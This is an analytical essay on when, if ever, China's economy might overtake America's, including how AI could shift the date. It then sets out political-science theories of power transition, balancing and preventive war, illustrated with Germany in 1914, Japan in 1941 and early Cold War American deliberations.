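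Inflation and exchange rates often offset each other. If prices rise more slowly in one country, its exports become cheaper, and its currency tends to strengthen. The yuan would have had to rise by about 13 per cent to offset America's higher inflation in those three years. It fell instead, partly because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, so investors could earn more by holding dollars.

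The Lowy Institute's projections offer a check on this explanation. In 2022, the chart data in its *Revising down the rise of China* had China's economy reaching 88 per cent of the size of America's by 2026 at market rates. The IMF now puts it at 66 per cent. At PPP, which should remove the effects of inflation and the exchange rate, the institute's *China relative to the US* projects 135 per cent for 2026. The IMF's current figure is 137 per cent, or about 130 without the World Bank's latest upward revision of China's GDP. Compared with the 130 figure, the projection was about 4 per cent too high for relative real output, while for relative size in dollars it was about a third too high.

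This calculation relies on China's official statistics. If China overstates its real growth, as autocracies often do, then Chinese prices fell by less than the official data imply, and weak growth explains more of the delay. The three causes also affect one another. A property slump, for example, can both slow growth and push down prices.

### Population, debt and productivity

China's longer-term problem is its shrinking population. The United Nations now expects the population to fall by more than half over the coming decades, faster than it previously forecast. Wells Fargo gives this as one reason for its 2049 date. Researchers at the World Inequality Lab in Paris expect China's share of the world's people to fall from about 17 per cent in 2025 to less than 8 per cent in 2100, according to Outlook Business' *India to Surpass China in Share of Global GDP by 2060*.

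A shrinking workforce can cancel out rising productivity. The Lowy Institute expects Chinese output per worker at PPP to rise from 31 per cent of the American level in 2020 to 52 per cent in 2050. But it expects China's total output to peak at 146 per cent of America's in the mid-2030s, then fall to 139 per cent by 2050, because China will have fewer workers.

The World Inequality Lab is far more optimistic about China's next decade, projecting that its economy will be twice the size of America's at PPP by 2035. China's economy was about a third larger in 2025, so it would have to grow about four percentage points a year faster than America's, roughly twice the margin the IMF expects for 2026 and 2027. Even so, the lab thinks India will overtake China around 2060, and that China is very unlikely to reach the 35 to 40 per cent of world output that the lab estimates the United States had around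 1950.

More recently, property and debt have held back growth. In the first nine months of 2026, investment in Chinese property fell by more than 20 per cent, while high-technology manufacturing output rose by 14.3 per cent, according to *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026), from the Ukrainian financial news site Мінфін. The economy as a whole grew by 4.6 per cent. Households tend to spend less when their homes lose value, and firms with unsold goods cut their prices. Chinese export prices have fallen by about 15 per cent since their 2023 peak.

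Falling prices also make debts harder to repay, because a firm's income shrinks while its debt stays the same. Action Forex reports that Chinese private debt is approaching record levels, and that China's public debt is larger than America's if it includes the debt of companies that local governments use to borrow. Wells Fargo thinks this raises the risk of a financial crisis, although its forecast of 2049 doesn't depend on one.

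If the workforce is shrinking, growth has to come from output per worker. In 2020 China's leader, Xi Jinping, said it was "entirely possible" to double the country's GDP by 2035 (Cox, *Will China's economy ever overtake America's in size?*). That requires average growth of 4.7 per cent a year. If the workforce shrank by half a per cent a year, output per worker would have to grow by more than 5 per cent a year. The IMF expects total growth of only 4 per cent in 2027. Capital Economics thinks that slowing productivity growth and the shrinking workforce will keep China from overtaking America.

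The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects China's potential growth to fall below America's between 2040 and 2045, according to *OECD long run 2025 digest*, Atelier Horizons' summary of the OECD's 2025 scenarios. Potential growth is the rate an economy can sustain without overheating. If China's lead in real growth shrank steadily from 2.2 percentage points in 2026 to zero in 2042, and the yuan moved just enough to offset differences in inflation, China's economy would peak at about 79 per cent of America's size and never overtake it.

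### How sensitive the dates are

According to the IMF's October 2026 figures, America's economy is about 1.5 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. Under the compounding formula, the number of years to parity is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.415, divided by the amount by which China's annual growth rate in dollars exceeds America's. Growth in dollars reflects inflation and exchange-rate changes as well as real growth.

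| China's lead in dollar growth | Years to parity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | never | – |
| 0.5 points | 83 | 2109 |
| 1 point | 42 | 2068 |
| 1.8 points | 23 | 2049 |
| 2.5 points | 17 | 2043 |
| 3.5 points | 12 | 2038 |

When China catches up depends much less on the starting GDP figures than on the difference in growth rates. An earlier set of IMF projections for 2026 put America's GDP at $31.8 trillion and China's at $20.7 trillion, according to Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*. From those figures, China would catch up in 17 years if it grew 2.5 percentage points faster than America each year, and in 43 years if it grew one point faster, almost the same as before.

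In April 2026, the IMF projected that by 2031 the American economy would grow by 20.5 per cent in dollars, to $39.0 trillion, and the Chinese economy by 31.9 per cent, to $27.5 trillion, according to NewsX's *Can India become the world's third largest economy by 2031*. China would be growing 1.8 percentage points a year faster. If that lead lasted, China would draw level in about 2049. But growth leads tend to fade, and if this one halved every ten years, China's economy would level off at about 86 per cent of America's.

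Wells Fargo extended the IMF forecasts available in early 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion, that on those figures China would never overtake America. The IMF forecasts only about five years ahead, so analysts who extend its figures have to assume that China's lead in growth rate will either hold steady or keep shrinking. That assumption alone can determine whether they project China to overtake around 2050 or never.

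The exchange rate matters at least as much. Wells Fargo reached its date of 2049 by assuming that the yuan rises by 1 per cent a year. When it instead used forward prices, the rates at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later, the date came forward eleven years, to 2038. Switching to the IMF's growth and inflation forecasts, with the same forward prices, then moved the date back one year, to 2039.

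Forward prices aren't a good guide to the yuan in the 2030s, however. They mostly reflect the difference between Chinese and American interest rates, which could disappear. The yuan could also recover some of the value it has lost since 2021. If Chinese prices, converted into dollars, returned to their 2021 level relative to American ones, China's economy would immediately be a little over 80 per cent the size of America's. If it then grew 1.8 percentage points a year faster than America's, it would reach parity in the late 2030s.

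### How AI could change the forecasts

AI would change the date of parity only if it raised growth more in one country than in the other. Suppose that China would otherwise overtake America in 2049, with its economy growing 1.8 percentage points a year faster. A one-off 10 per cent boost to American GDP that China never matched would delay parity by about five years. If AI permanently added one point a year to American growth alone, parity would come in the late 2070s. If it added two points, China would fall further behind every year. An extra point for China alone would bring the date forward to about 2041.

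AI's clearest effect on American GDP so far has come from spending on data centres, chips and software. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. But America imports much of the equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. The IMF expects those imports to offset the boost from AI investment, according to The Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF has raised its forecasts for several countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea and Malaysia, but warns that investment could collapse if AI proves less profitable than investors hope.

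The Council of Economic Advisers also compares what the two countries put into AI. Its report promotes the White House's AI policies, though much of the data comes from outside groups such as Stanford University and the research organisation Epoch AI. According to the report, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, and almost all Chinese models were trained on American hardware. But the 74 per cent figure comes from a sample that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI cluster capacity, so the sample could easily miss much of China's.

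The investment figures probably exaggerate America's lead. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese ones. These figures exclude what large technology firms spend on their own data centres, as well as government money, which the Council of Economic Advisers puts at about $56 billion in China in 2025. The headline of the news story the council cites for that number puts total Chinese AI investment that year at $98 billion, far more than the private figure.

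China has the advantage in electricity and manufacturing. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and accounts for more than a quarter of world manufacturing output, compared with about a sixth for America. Its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

It is harder to compare how widely the two countries use AI. The US Census Bureau found that about 10 per cent of American firms used it to produce goods or services in September 2025. The Council of Economic Advisers takes some of its international figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company offers its services in China.

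Which of these advantages matters more depends on the kind of work AI takes over. Software that replaces office workers needs mostly computing power, where the United States leads. Robots that replace factory workers, builders and carers also need metal, motors and a great deal of electricity. If machines could do most of that work, China's shrinking workforce would be much less of a handicap, which would remove one of the main reasons for forecasting that China will never overtake America. America would also gain less from its growing population.

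AI could also bring Chinese prices closer to American ones, if machines provided local services in both countries. Because China's economy is already larger at PPP, it could then overtake America's at market exchange rates without growing any faster than it does now.

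## What do theories of rising and falling powers predict?

Forecasts that China will overtake America attract attention partly because many people expect overtaking to lead to war. Political scientists have several theories about this, most based on cases in which a rising state caught up with the leading one. A state that outgrew the world would instead leave behind rivals that had once been close to it. Some of the theories imply that its widening lead would discourage rivals from fighting, and others that it would unite them.

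### Why leaders lose their place

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed *power transition theory* in 1958. In his account, the strongest state and its friends set up an international order that suits them. Other countries industrialise later, and a populous one may eventually rival the leader. By then the established powers have divided the benefits of the order among themselves, and they seldom offer a newcomer more than a small share. A newcomer that resents this may fight for a better position once it nears parity (roughly equal power). War is unlikely while the leader is far ahead, because dissatisfied states are too weak to win.

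Robert Gilpin put more weight on the leader's own costs in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that a state expands as long as the benefits exceed the costs. Its costs then keep rising, because it has more to defend and its people consume more and invest less. Its techniques also spread to rivals that did not pay to develop them. Eventually the leader has more territory and influence than its strength can support. Gilpin thought a *hegemonic war*, in which the major states fight over who will dominate, had usually resolved this imbalance.

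George Modelski and William Thompson see a more regular pattern, in which leadership of the world's oceans and trade changes about once a century. They count five periods of leadership, by Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States, each of which emerged from a long global war. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), they link each period to two bursts of growth in new industries, one before the war and one after it. For America, the first burst was in steel, chemicals and electricity, and the second in cars, aircraft and electronics. They argue that a leader declines when the next new industries grow up elsewhere. But five periods are very few to establish a cycle, and Modelski and Thompson chose the important industries knowing which countries had won. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also disputes the emphasis on new industries, arguing that adopting a technology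 widely matters more than pioneering it.

In his 1987 history of the great powers, Kennedy attributed their decline to *imperial overstretch*. A growing economy pays for armed forces, which take on commitments abroad. When growth slows, the commitments remain, and defending them uses money that could have gone into investment, which slows growth further. Kennedy suggested that military spending above 10 per cent of national output, or above 5 per cent in a weak economy, would probably hold back growth if it continued for a long time. The Soviet Union, which spent 12 to 16 per cent, fits this explanation well.

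Many readers took Kennedy's book mainly as a warning about America, which then became more dominant. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), quote Kennedy's 2002 remark that he had found no disparity of power comparable to America's lead in five centuries of military statistics. In a symposium on their book, Simms (2011) recalled that forecasters who predicted American decline from a budget deficit had failed to foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall and the twenty years of American hegemony that followed. Overstretch may still be a danger, but it has not been a reliable way to predict which power will decline next.

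### Does overtaking lead to war?

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler tested power transition theory on the strongest states from 1860 to the 1970s. They divided this span into periods of about two decades and measured power by gross national product. They counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's output, and checked whether one overtook the other during each period. Each entry in the table is one pair of leading states in one period.

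| Relative power | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, with overtaking | 5 | 5 |

All five entries for war are in the bottom row. If war were unrelated to overtaking, the chance of this would be only 1.6 per cent. But Organski and Kugler studied four wars, so at least two of the five entries come from the same war. If the entries represented three independent wars, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Half of the overtakings passed peacefully, so on this evidence overtaking makes war possible but not certain.

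A state that outgrew the rest of the world would move into the table's top row, where the evidence is weakest. The four pairs of unequal states in that row all stayed at peace. But only five of the table's twenty entries are wars, so even if inequality made no difference, there would be a 28 per cent chance that none of those four was a war. The table is therefore compatible with the idea that a large lead keeps the peace, but gives it little support.

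Later studies have supported parts of the theory. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama found in 1988 that overtaking was linked to war among the great powers generally, not only the few strongest. Woosang Kim added allies' strength to each side and found that parity still mattered but overtaking mattered little. In 1997 Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park found that the results depended on how they measured power. Douglas Lemke extended the theory to regional rivalries. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) count that extension as real progress, but they find the research much weaker on when such wars start, who starts them and why. For example, Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it drew level, but he and Kugler found that the wars came after the overtaking.

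The choice of measure affects how the theory applies today. At market exchange rates, China's economy has not yet reached 80 per cent of America's, Organski and Kugler's lower limit for parity. At purchasing power parity, it has already overtaken America's and grown beyond the upper limit.

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) popularized a similar idea as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison lists 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

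Some of these are poor examples of overtaking. On Maddison's figures, Japan's economy was about a fifth of the size of America's when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Soviet economy never came close to the size of America's, and reunified Germany rose inside the European Union. But excluding these three cases raises the proportion that ended in war, from 12 of 16 to 11 of 13, because two of the three were peaceful.

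The cases that Allison left out are a bigger problem. America's economy passed China's around 1890, and Japan's passed the Soviet Union's in the late 1980s. Neither event led to war. People tend to remember an overtaking when a conflict followed it. Adding ten missing peaceful cases to the list would lower the proportion ending in war from three-quarters to under a half. Calculating the risk requires a full list of overtakings, compiled without regard to what happened next.

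*Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book in which the political scientist Steve Chan criticizes both Allison and power transition theory. Chan worries that leaders who believe in a trap will treat each other as enemies and so cause a war. Two of the reviewers, Tadeusz Kugler and J. Patrick Rhamey, defend power transition theory, which is older than Allison's work, and come close to accusing him of repackaging it.

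### Why Britain accepted American primacy

The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, so any theory that links overtaking to war has to explain this case. The American economy became the larger one in the early 1870s, and from the mid-1890s Britain gave way in a series of disputes. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed, and in 1901 it gave up its claim to joint control of a future Central American canal. In 1903 a British judge voted with the Americans over the border of Alaska. By 1906 Britain had withdrawn its main squadron from the Caribbean and its last regular garrisons from Canada.

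Power transition theorists usually explain this by saying that the United States was satisfied with the British-led order. It borrowed in London, sold much of its produce to Britain and had a similar legal system. But it also had high tariffs and wanted Britain to have less influence in the Americas. If scholars decide whether a rising state was satisfied only after seeing whether it fought, no outcome could disprove the theory. Rhamey concedes in his review of Chan that researchers have not fully solved the problem of measuring dissatisfaction.

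Others credit democracy or a shared culture. These may have helped both publics accept a settlement, and by 1900 many people in each country saw the other as a natural friend. But they do not explain why Britain started giving way when it did, since the two countries had already had a common language and elected legislatures during decades of quarrels.

Britain's other rivals explain the timing better. France and Russia threatened its empire, and in January 1896, during the Venezuelan dispute, the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boers of southern Africa on defeating a raid from British territory. Germany began building a large battle fleet two years later. Britain could not easily defend Canada against an American invasion, and a war with the United States would have left it weaker against enemies nearer home. It therefore gave way to the United States, which was its largest and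 fastest-growing rival but also the most distant, and had a tiny army.

America's lead over Britain in output kept growing for decades afterwards, and the other powers did not unite against it. The closest they came was the pact that Germany, Italy and Japan signed in 1940, partly to keep the United States out of their wars. This counts against the idea that a lead in output is enough to provoke a hostile coalition. It is weaker evidence about a leader that turns its output into military power straight away.

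### Do other states combine against the strongest?

*Balance-of-power theory* predicts almost the opposite of Organski's theory. Waltz set out its best-known modern version in 1979. He argued that states fear any state strong enough to dominate the rest, because no higher authority protects them. They respond by arming and copying the leader's methods, which Waltz called internal balancing, or by forming alliances, which he called external balancing. On this view, a state that keeps growing stronger should face a growing coalition. Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, describes it as a "seemingly ironclad rule" that such states provoke balancing and lose to it.

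Waltz and Layne both expected other powers to balance against the United States after the Soviet Union dissolved. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that American dominance would be durable and peaceful as long as the United States stayed involved abroad. Events over the next few years supported his view. Brooks and Wohlforth report that no coalition formed against the United States and that NATO, the American-led alliance, gained members. The American share of the major powers' military spending rose from 47 per cent in 1991 to 66 per cent in 2006.

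They explain this with a threshold. While a state is still trying to become dominant, each increase in its strength gives others more reason to resist. Once its lead is large enough, further increases make resistance harder and less likely. The United States was spending about 4 per cent of its GDP on defence, compared with an average of 7.5 per cent during the Cold War, so it could have responded to a challenge by spending far more.

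A rough calculation shows where such a threshold might lie. Let s be the leader's share of world output, and let e be the fraction of their own output that the other states can effectively pool, after allowing for disputes and for members that leave the work to others. They can match the leader only if:

e × (1 − s) ≥ s, or s ≤ e / (1 + e)

If the others cooperate perfectly, e is 1 and the threshold is half of world output. If they can pool only half of their output, the threshold falls to a third, and if they can pool only a third of their output, it falls to a quarter. This may be why the United States, with a quarter of world output, could be too strong to balance even though the other countries together produced three times as much. Several of the largest of those other economies were also American allies.

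Layne thinks critics define balancing too narrowly. He counts *leash-slipping*, in which states build up their forces so that they can act independently of the leader, even though they do not expect it to attack them. He also mentions *economic prebalancing*, in which a state first closes the economic and technological gap so that it can compete militarily later. Prebalancing would be the natural response to a rival outgrowing everyone else, but it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary wish to get richer.

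A more recent Cato Institute article argues that the return of balancing, especially by China, shows that the world is no longer unipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth still considered it unipolar in 2023. Both sides risk circular reasoning. If the absence of balancing proves that a lead has passed the threshold, and the return of balancing proves that the lead has shrunk, no evidence could count against the theory. A proper test would set the threshold before checking whether states balance.

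Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that unipolarity, the dominance of one state, has not been peaceful, above all for the United States. It fought Iraq twice, Serbia once and the Taliban for twenty years, and none of these opponents was a great power. A state that outgrew the rest of the world might therefore avoid war with its main rivals but still often fight smaller states.

### Land powers, sea powers and ancient empires

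Balancing has been common in Europe. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) finds that great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not leading land powers that were further from doing so. The great powers did not oppose comparably dominant sea powers in the same way. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examines five centuries of alliances and finds that when power at sea became more concentrated, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against the leading sea power, and more states allied with it.

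Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than their neighbours' territory. A state that outgrew others through its own industry, and had no wish to conquer them, might look as harmless as a sea power. But sea powers also reassured others because they seldom had armies large enough to occupy a great power. If the leading state could build millions of military drones, its rivals might see it as a land power even if it lay across an ocean.

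*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests balance-of-power theory outside modern Europe. Its eight case studies include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the warring states of China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. If the theory holds everywhere, attempts at dominance should usually have failed, but one state repeatedly came to dominate most of its region.

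The victims often had reasons not to cooperate. A distant state could leave the fighting to the leader's neighbours, and a neighbour might submit because resistance looked hopeless. States often could not tell which of several strong powers was the real threat. The expanding state could exploit this by bribing or threatening its rivals one at a time. Qin, which unified China in 221 BCE, used these tactics while its rivals made and broke alliances against it. Kaufman and colleagues also suggest that Europe was different partly because new powers from outside, notably Russia and the United States, joined the contest when an existing power came close to dominating. If one state were outgrowing the whole world, there would be no outsiders left to join.

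Most of these leading ancient states gained power by conquering farmland, and none faced nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to how often growth alone would produce a dominant state. They are more useful for judging whether coalitions form in time, because free-riding and doubts about who is dangerous do not depend on how the leader gets stronger. Those problems might even be worse if the leader only grew, because without an invasion the other states would have no obvious moment to unite.

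### What a widening lead would mean

None of the theories was designed mainly to explain a leader that grows faster than everyone else for a long time, but each has implications for that case.

| Theory | Main source of danger | If the leader keeps pulling away |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | A dissatisfied challenger reaches parity | War becomes less likely |
| Hegemonic war | The leader's costs rise while rivals gain on it | The order lasts while growth covers the rising costs |
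| Long cycles | New industries arise in another country | Leadership lasts if the next industries start in the same place |
| Imperial overstretch | Commitments grow faster than output | Existing commitments become easier to afford |
| Balance of power | One state comes close to dominance | Rivals arm and form a coalition |
| Unipolar stability | The lead shrinks below the threshold | Rivals give up on balancing |

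The main disagreement is between power transition theory and balance-of-power theory, which may describe different stages of the same process. A leader that pulls away from its rivals starts out nearly equal to them, a situation Organski considered dangerous. As its share of world output rises towards half, its rivals have good reason to combine, and together they still produce more than it does. Once its share passes half, they could not match it even if they cooperated perfectly. On this reading, the risk of a hostile coalition would first rise and then fall as the lead grew.

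Nuclear weapons complicate the last stage. Power transition theorists expect calm under a dominant leader because weaker states cannot win a war, but a weaker state with nuclear weapons might not need to win. Organski and Kugler, however, found that nuclear arsenals had not changed the underlying structure of power in international politics. Many other scholars think nuclear deterrence is the main reason the superpowers did not fight each other directly during the Cold War.

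### If the change takes years

All these theories assume that power shifts slowly enough for governments to notice and respond. Organski had industrialisation in mind, which takes generations. If parity means that the smaller of two economies is at least 80 per cent of the size of the larger, a state that grows one percentage point a year faster than its rival takes 45 years to go from 80 per cent of the rival's size to 125 per cent. At three points it takes 15 years, and at ten points it takes less than five. A transition that fast would not show up clearly in Organski and Kugler's twenty-year periods.

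A shorter time near parity would not necessarily be safer. A newcomer would have less time to become dissatisfied with an established order, but its leaders would also have less time to offer the newcomer a larger share. A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind within a few years might also decide to attack early. Organski and Kugler found that defeated countries returned to their earlier growth path in less than two decades, so the wars they studied did little to hold a rival back permanently. But with a growth differential of ten points a year, a twenty-year delay would change the economies' relative size more than sevenfold.

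Balance-of-power theory makes the doubtful assumption that a coalition can form before the leader becomes too strong for it. Prussia unified Germany in 1871, but France and Russia did not ally against it until 1894, and Britain did not settle its differences with France until 1904 or with Russia until 1907. Over those 36 years, Germany's economy grew less than one percentage point a year faster than Britain's. A state that outgrew the rest of the world by ten points a year would go from a quarter of world output to 92 per cent in the same time.

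Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. The Western allies founded NATO in 1949, four years after the Second World War. In four years, the same ten-point lead would raise a state's share from 25 to only 33 per cent. But the Soviet army was already in central Europe, and the strongest country organised the alliance. If the strongest country were itself pulling away, its rivals would have to organise themselves, perhaps with little more than growth statistics as evidence that they should.

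## When do declining powers attack before they are overtaken?

A state that is falling behind can attack without a coalition while it still has a good chance of winning. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) traces such attacks to leaders who see their military power declining relative to a rival's and fear what will follow. In his terms, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because it was aimed at a weapon Iraq did not yet have, while its attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was pre-emptive, because Israel expected an assault at any moment.

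The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But in his later article *Preventive War*, Levy says he can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. He expects the motive to be strongest when a state's leaders foresee a large, fast and permanent loss of power, think the rival will exploit it, and believe they could win now with bearable losses. Allies, rearmament or an economic revival would give them other ways to stay safe. Levy also cites the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that decline is more dangerous in a bipolar world than in one with several great powers, where a declining state can find allies more easily and attacking one rival would leave it weaker against the others.

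### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states disputing a province would both do better to divide it according to their chances of winning than to fight over it. But those chances may change, and nobody can enforce a rising state's promise to respect today's division. Once that state is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state must then give way or fight from a worse position. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) calls this a commitment problem.

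The problem arises even if both governments know each other's strength and intentions exactly and want to avoid war. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects the rising state to attack. He sees one possible remedy in the rising state giving up some of its new strength, since it may do better that way than by being attacked. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

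*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism in some other conflicts. For example, if striking first brings a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent. In each case, war becomes likely when power shifts substantially in a short time.

### When attacking pays

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's prize at a fraction d of this year's. If d is 0.9, holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A war gives the winner the prize forever and does one-off damage worth c to the declining state. The declining state's chance of winning is p this year and q in every later year.

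If the declining state attacks now, it can expect:

p/(1−d) − c

If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year, the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war, so the declining state will get what a war would then be worth, q/(1−d) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + d × (q/(1−d) − c)

Attacking is better than waiting if:

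(p − dq)/(1−d) > 1 + (1−d)c

This is Fearon's condition, rewritten using the declining state's chances of winning instead of the rising state's. The table applies it with d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 1.

| Later chance of winning (q) | Left side | Right side | Value of attacking | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5 | 2.8 | War |

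In the second case, the rising state would have to concede 3.2 times the annual prize this year to keep the peace. It can concede at most the whole prize, so war follows. The same total decline would not lead to war if it were gradual. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.3 over six years, by 0.05 a year, the rising state could keep the peace every year by conceding 95 per cent of the prize in the first year and less each year after that.

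Economic growth usually changes the odds of victory slowly. Suppose, crudely, that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined output. If two economies start out equal and one grows three percentage points faster, the slower one's chance falls by less than one point in the first year. With d = 0.9 and c = 1, the slower state would attack only if the gap in growth rates were at least about 27 points. More patient governments would attack over a smaller gap, because they care more about the distant future. If d were 0.97, about 7 points would be enough. China's economy outgrew America's by about eight points a year in the 2000s and the United States did not attack, but China had nuclear weapons, which made c far larger than 1.

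The condition rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that both governments know the odds, care only about average outcomes, and act as single decision-makers. The prize can be divided in any proportion, holding more of it does not make a state stronger, and the rising state makes all the offers. The condition also assumes that war settles the matter permanently, whereas the defeated countries that Organski and Kugler studied recovered within two decades. The possibility of recovery matters less to an impatient government. The next twenty years account for 88 per cent of the prize's total value if d is 0.9, but only 46 per cent if d is 0.97.

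Treating the losses from war as a fixed amount also makes them look small to patient states, since the losses happen once and the prize lasts forever. Powell thinks it may be more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the prize. If that fraction is f and governments are very patient, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than f/(1−f). A fall of about 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, but no fall is large enough if it would destroy half.

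Powell describes another motive for attacking that does not require decline. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper than guarding against it forever.

### Germany in 1914

In 1914, German leaders were worried about Russia's growing strength. Russia had started a large rearmament programme in 1912 and planned to finish it in 1917, along with new railways that would speed up its mobilisation. According to Levy, German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that he thought war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

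Germany's economy grew slightly faster than Russia's between 1870 and 1913, by Maddison's figures, but a particular Russian military programme with a completion date alarmed the German generals. The programme could change the odds much faster than economic growth could.

Fearon uses the case to illustrate the commitment problem. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and Austrian and German leaders feared that this would break up the Austro-Hungarian empire. Russia might have preferred to promise restraint if that would have prevented a war. But Austria could not have held Russia to that promise once the Russian army was stronger.

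Historians disagree about whether Germany chose war for this reason. Fritz Fischer, whose work in the 1960s put most of the blame on Germany, called the war aggressive rather than preventive. He would have called it preventive only if Russia had really intended to attack within a few years. Levy objects that the attacker's motive depends on what its leaders believed, and adds that Fischer's narrow definition conveniently supported his case for German guilt. Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that German leaders wanted a major war before Russia grew too strong, and steered the July 1914 crisis towards one while making Russia look responsible.

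In early July 1914, just after Germany had promised to back Austria, Kurt Riezler recorded a conversation with the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, whom he served as an aide, about Russia's fast-growing military power and Austria's weakness. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, accepts that Bethmann was afraid, but thinks that at this point he was only trying to support an ally, without much thought.

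Bethmann's later conduct does not settle the argument. He insisted that Russia mobilise first, which would have made sense if he wanted a preventive war and needed someone to blame. It would also have made sense if he wanted a war of conquest, or if he still hoped to avoid war and needed public support in case he failed. The evidence that German leaders feared Russia's rise is much stronger than the evidence that they planned a war to stop it.

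### Japan in 1941

Levy calls Japan's attack on the much stronger United States an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars. Weaker states usually have too little chance of winning. In the model, with d = 0.9 and c = 1, a state with less than a 20 per cent chance of winning will not attack, however fast its prospects are falling.

Japan's prospects were worsening fast. It had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's navy had enough fuel for perhaps two years. The United States had also started building a far larger fleet in 1940, so Japan's naval position in the Pacific would get worse even if it found more oil. Its leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and hold a defensive line until the Americans accepted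 a settlement. They did not expect to conquer America, and this plan gave them better odds than a war to the finish, but they badly misjudged how the United States would react.

Copeland regards Japan's attack as a desperate preventive war, launched because its leaders expected the country to decline without access to trade. But much of that expected decline resulted from Japan's own policy. The United States would probably have resumed the oil trade if Japan had withdrawn from China and Indochina, which Japan's leaders refused to do. Levy suggests that the United States may also have had a preventive motive, applying pressure partly to stop Japan's expansion from weakening America's global position.

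Psychology may help explain why Japan took such a gamble. Levy cites evidence that people accept more risk when every option looks like a loss, whereas in the model they weigh gains and losses equally. If he is right, a declining government may attack at odds too poor to justify war under the model.

### Why the United States held back

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A year later, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, and American officials expected this lead to shrink. Zelikow says the United States considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech.

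American officials doubted that a preventive war would work. A military study in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army might then have overrun western Europe. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, also said that a surprise attack would be morally repugnant to many Americans. President Eisenhower's government formally ruled out preventive war in 1954.

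China was a much weaker target. In 1963 President Kennedy's government asked Soviet leaders about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but they showed no interest. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China tested a bomb the next month. State Department analysts had argued that a Chinese bomb would barely change the balance of power and that a strike would only delay the bomb. In the model's terms, America expected a large fall in p against the Soviet Union, but a war would have been very destructive. It expected only a small fall in p against China.

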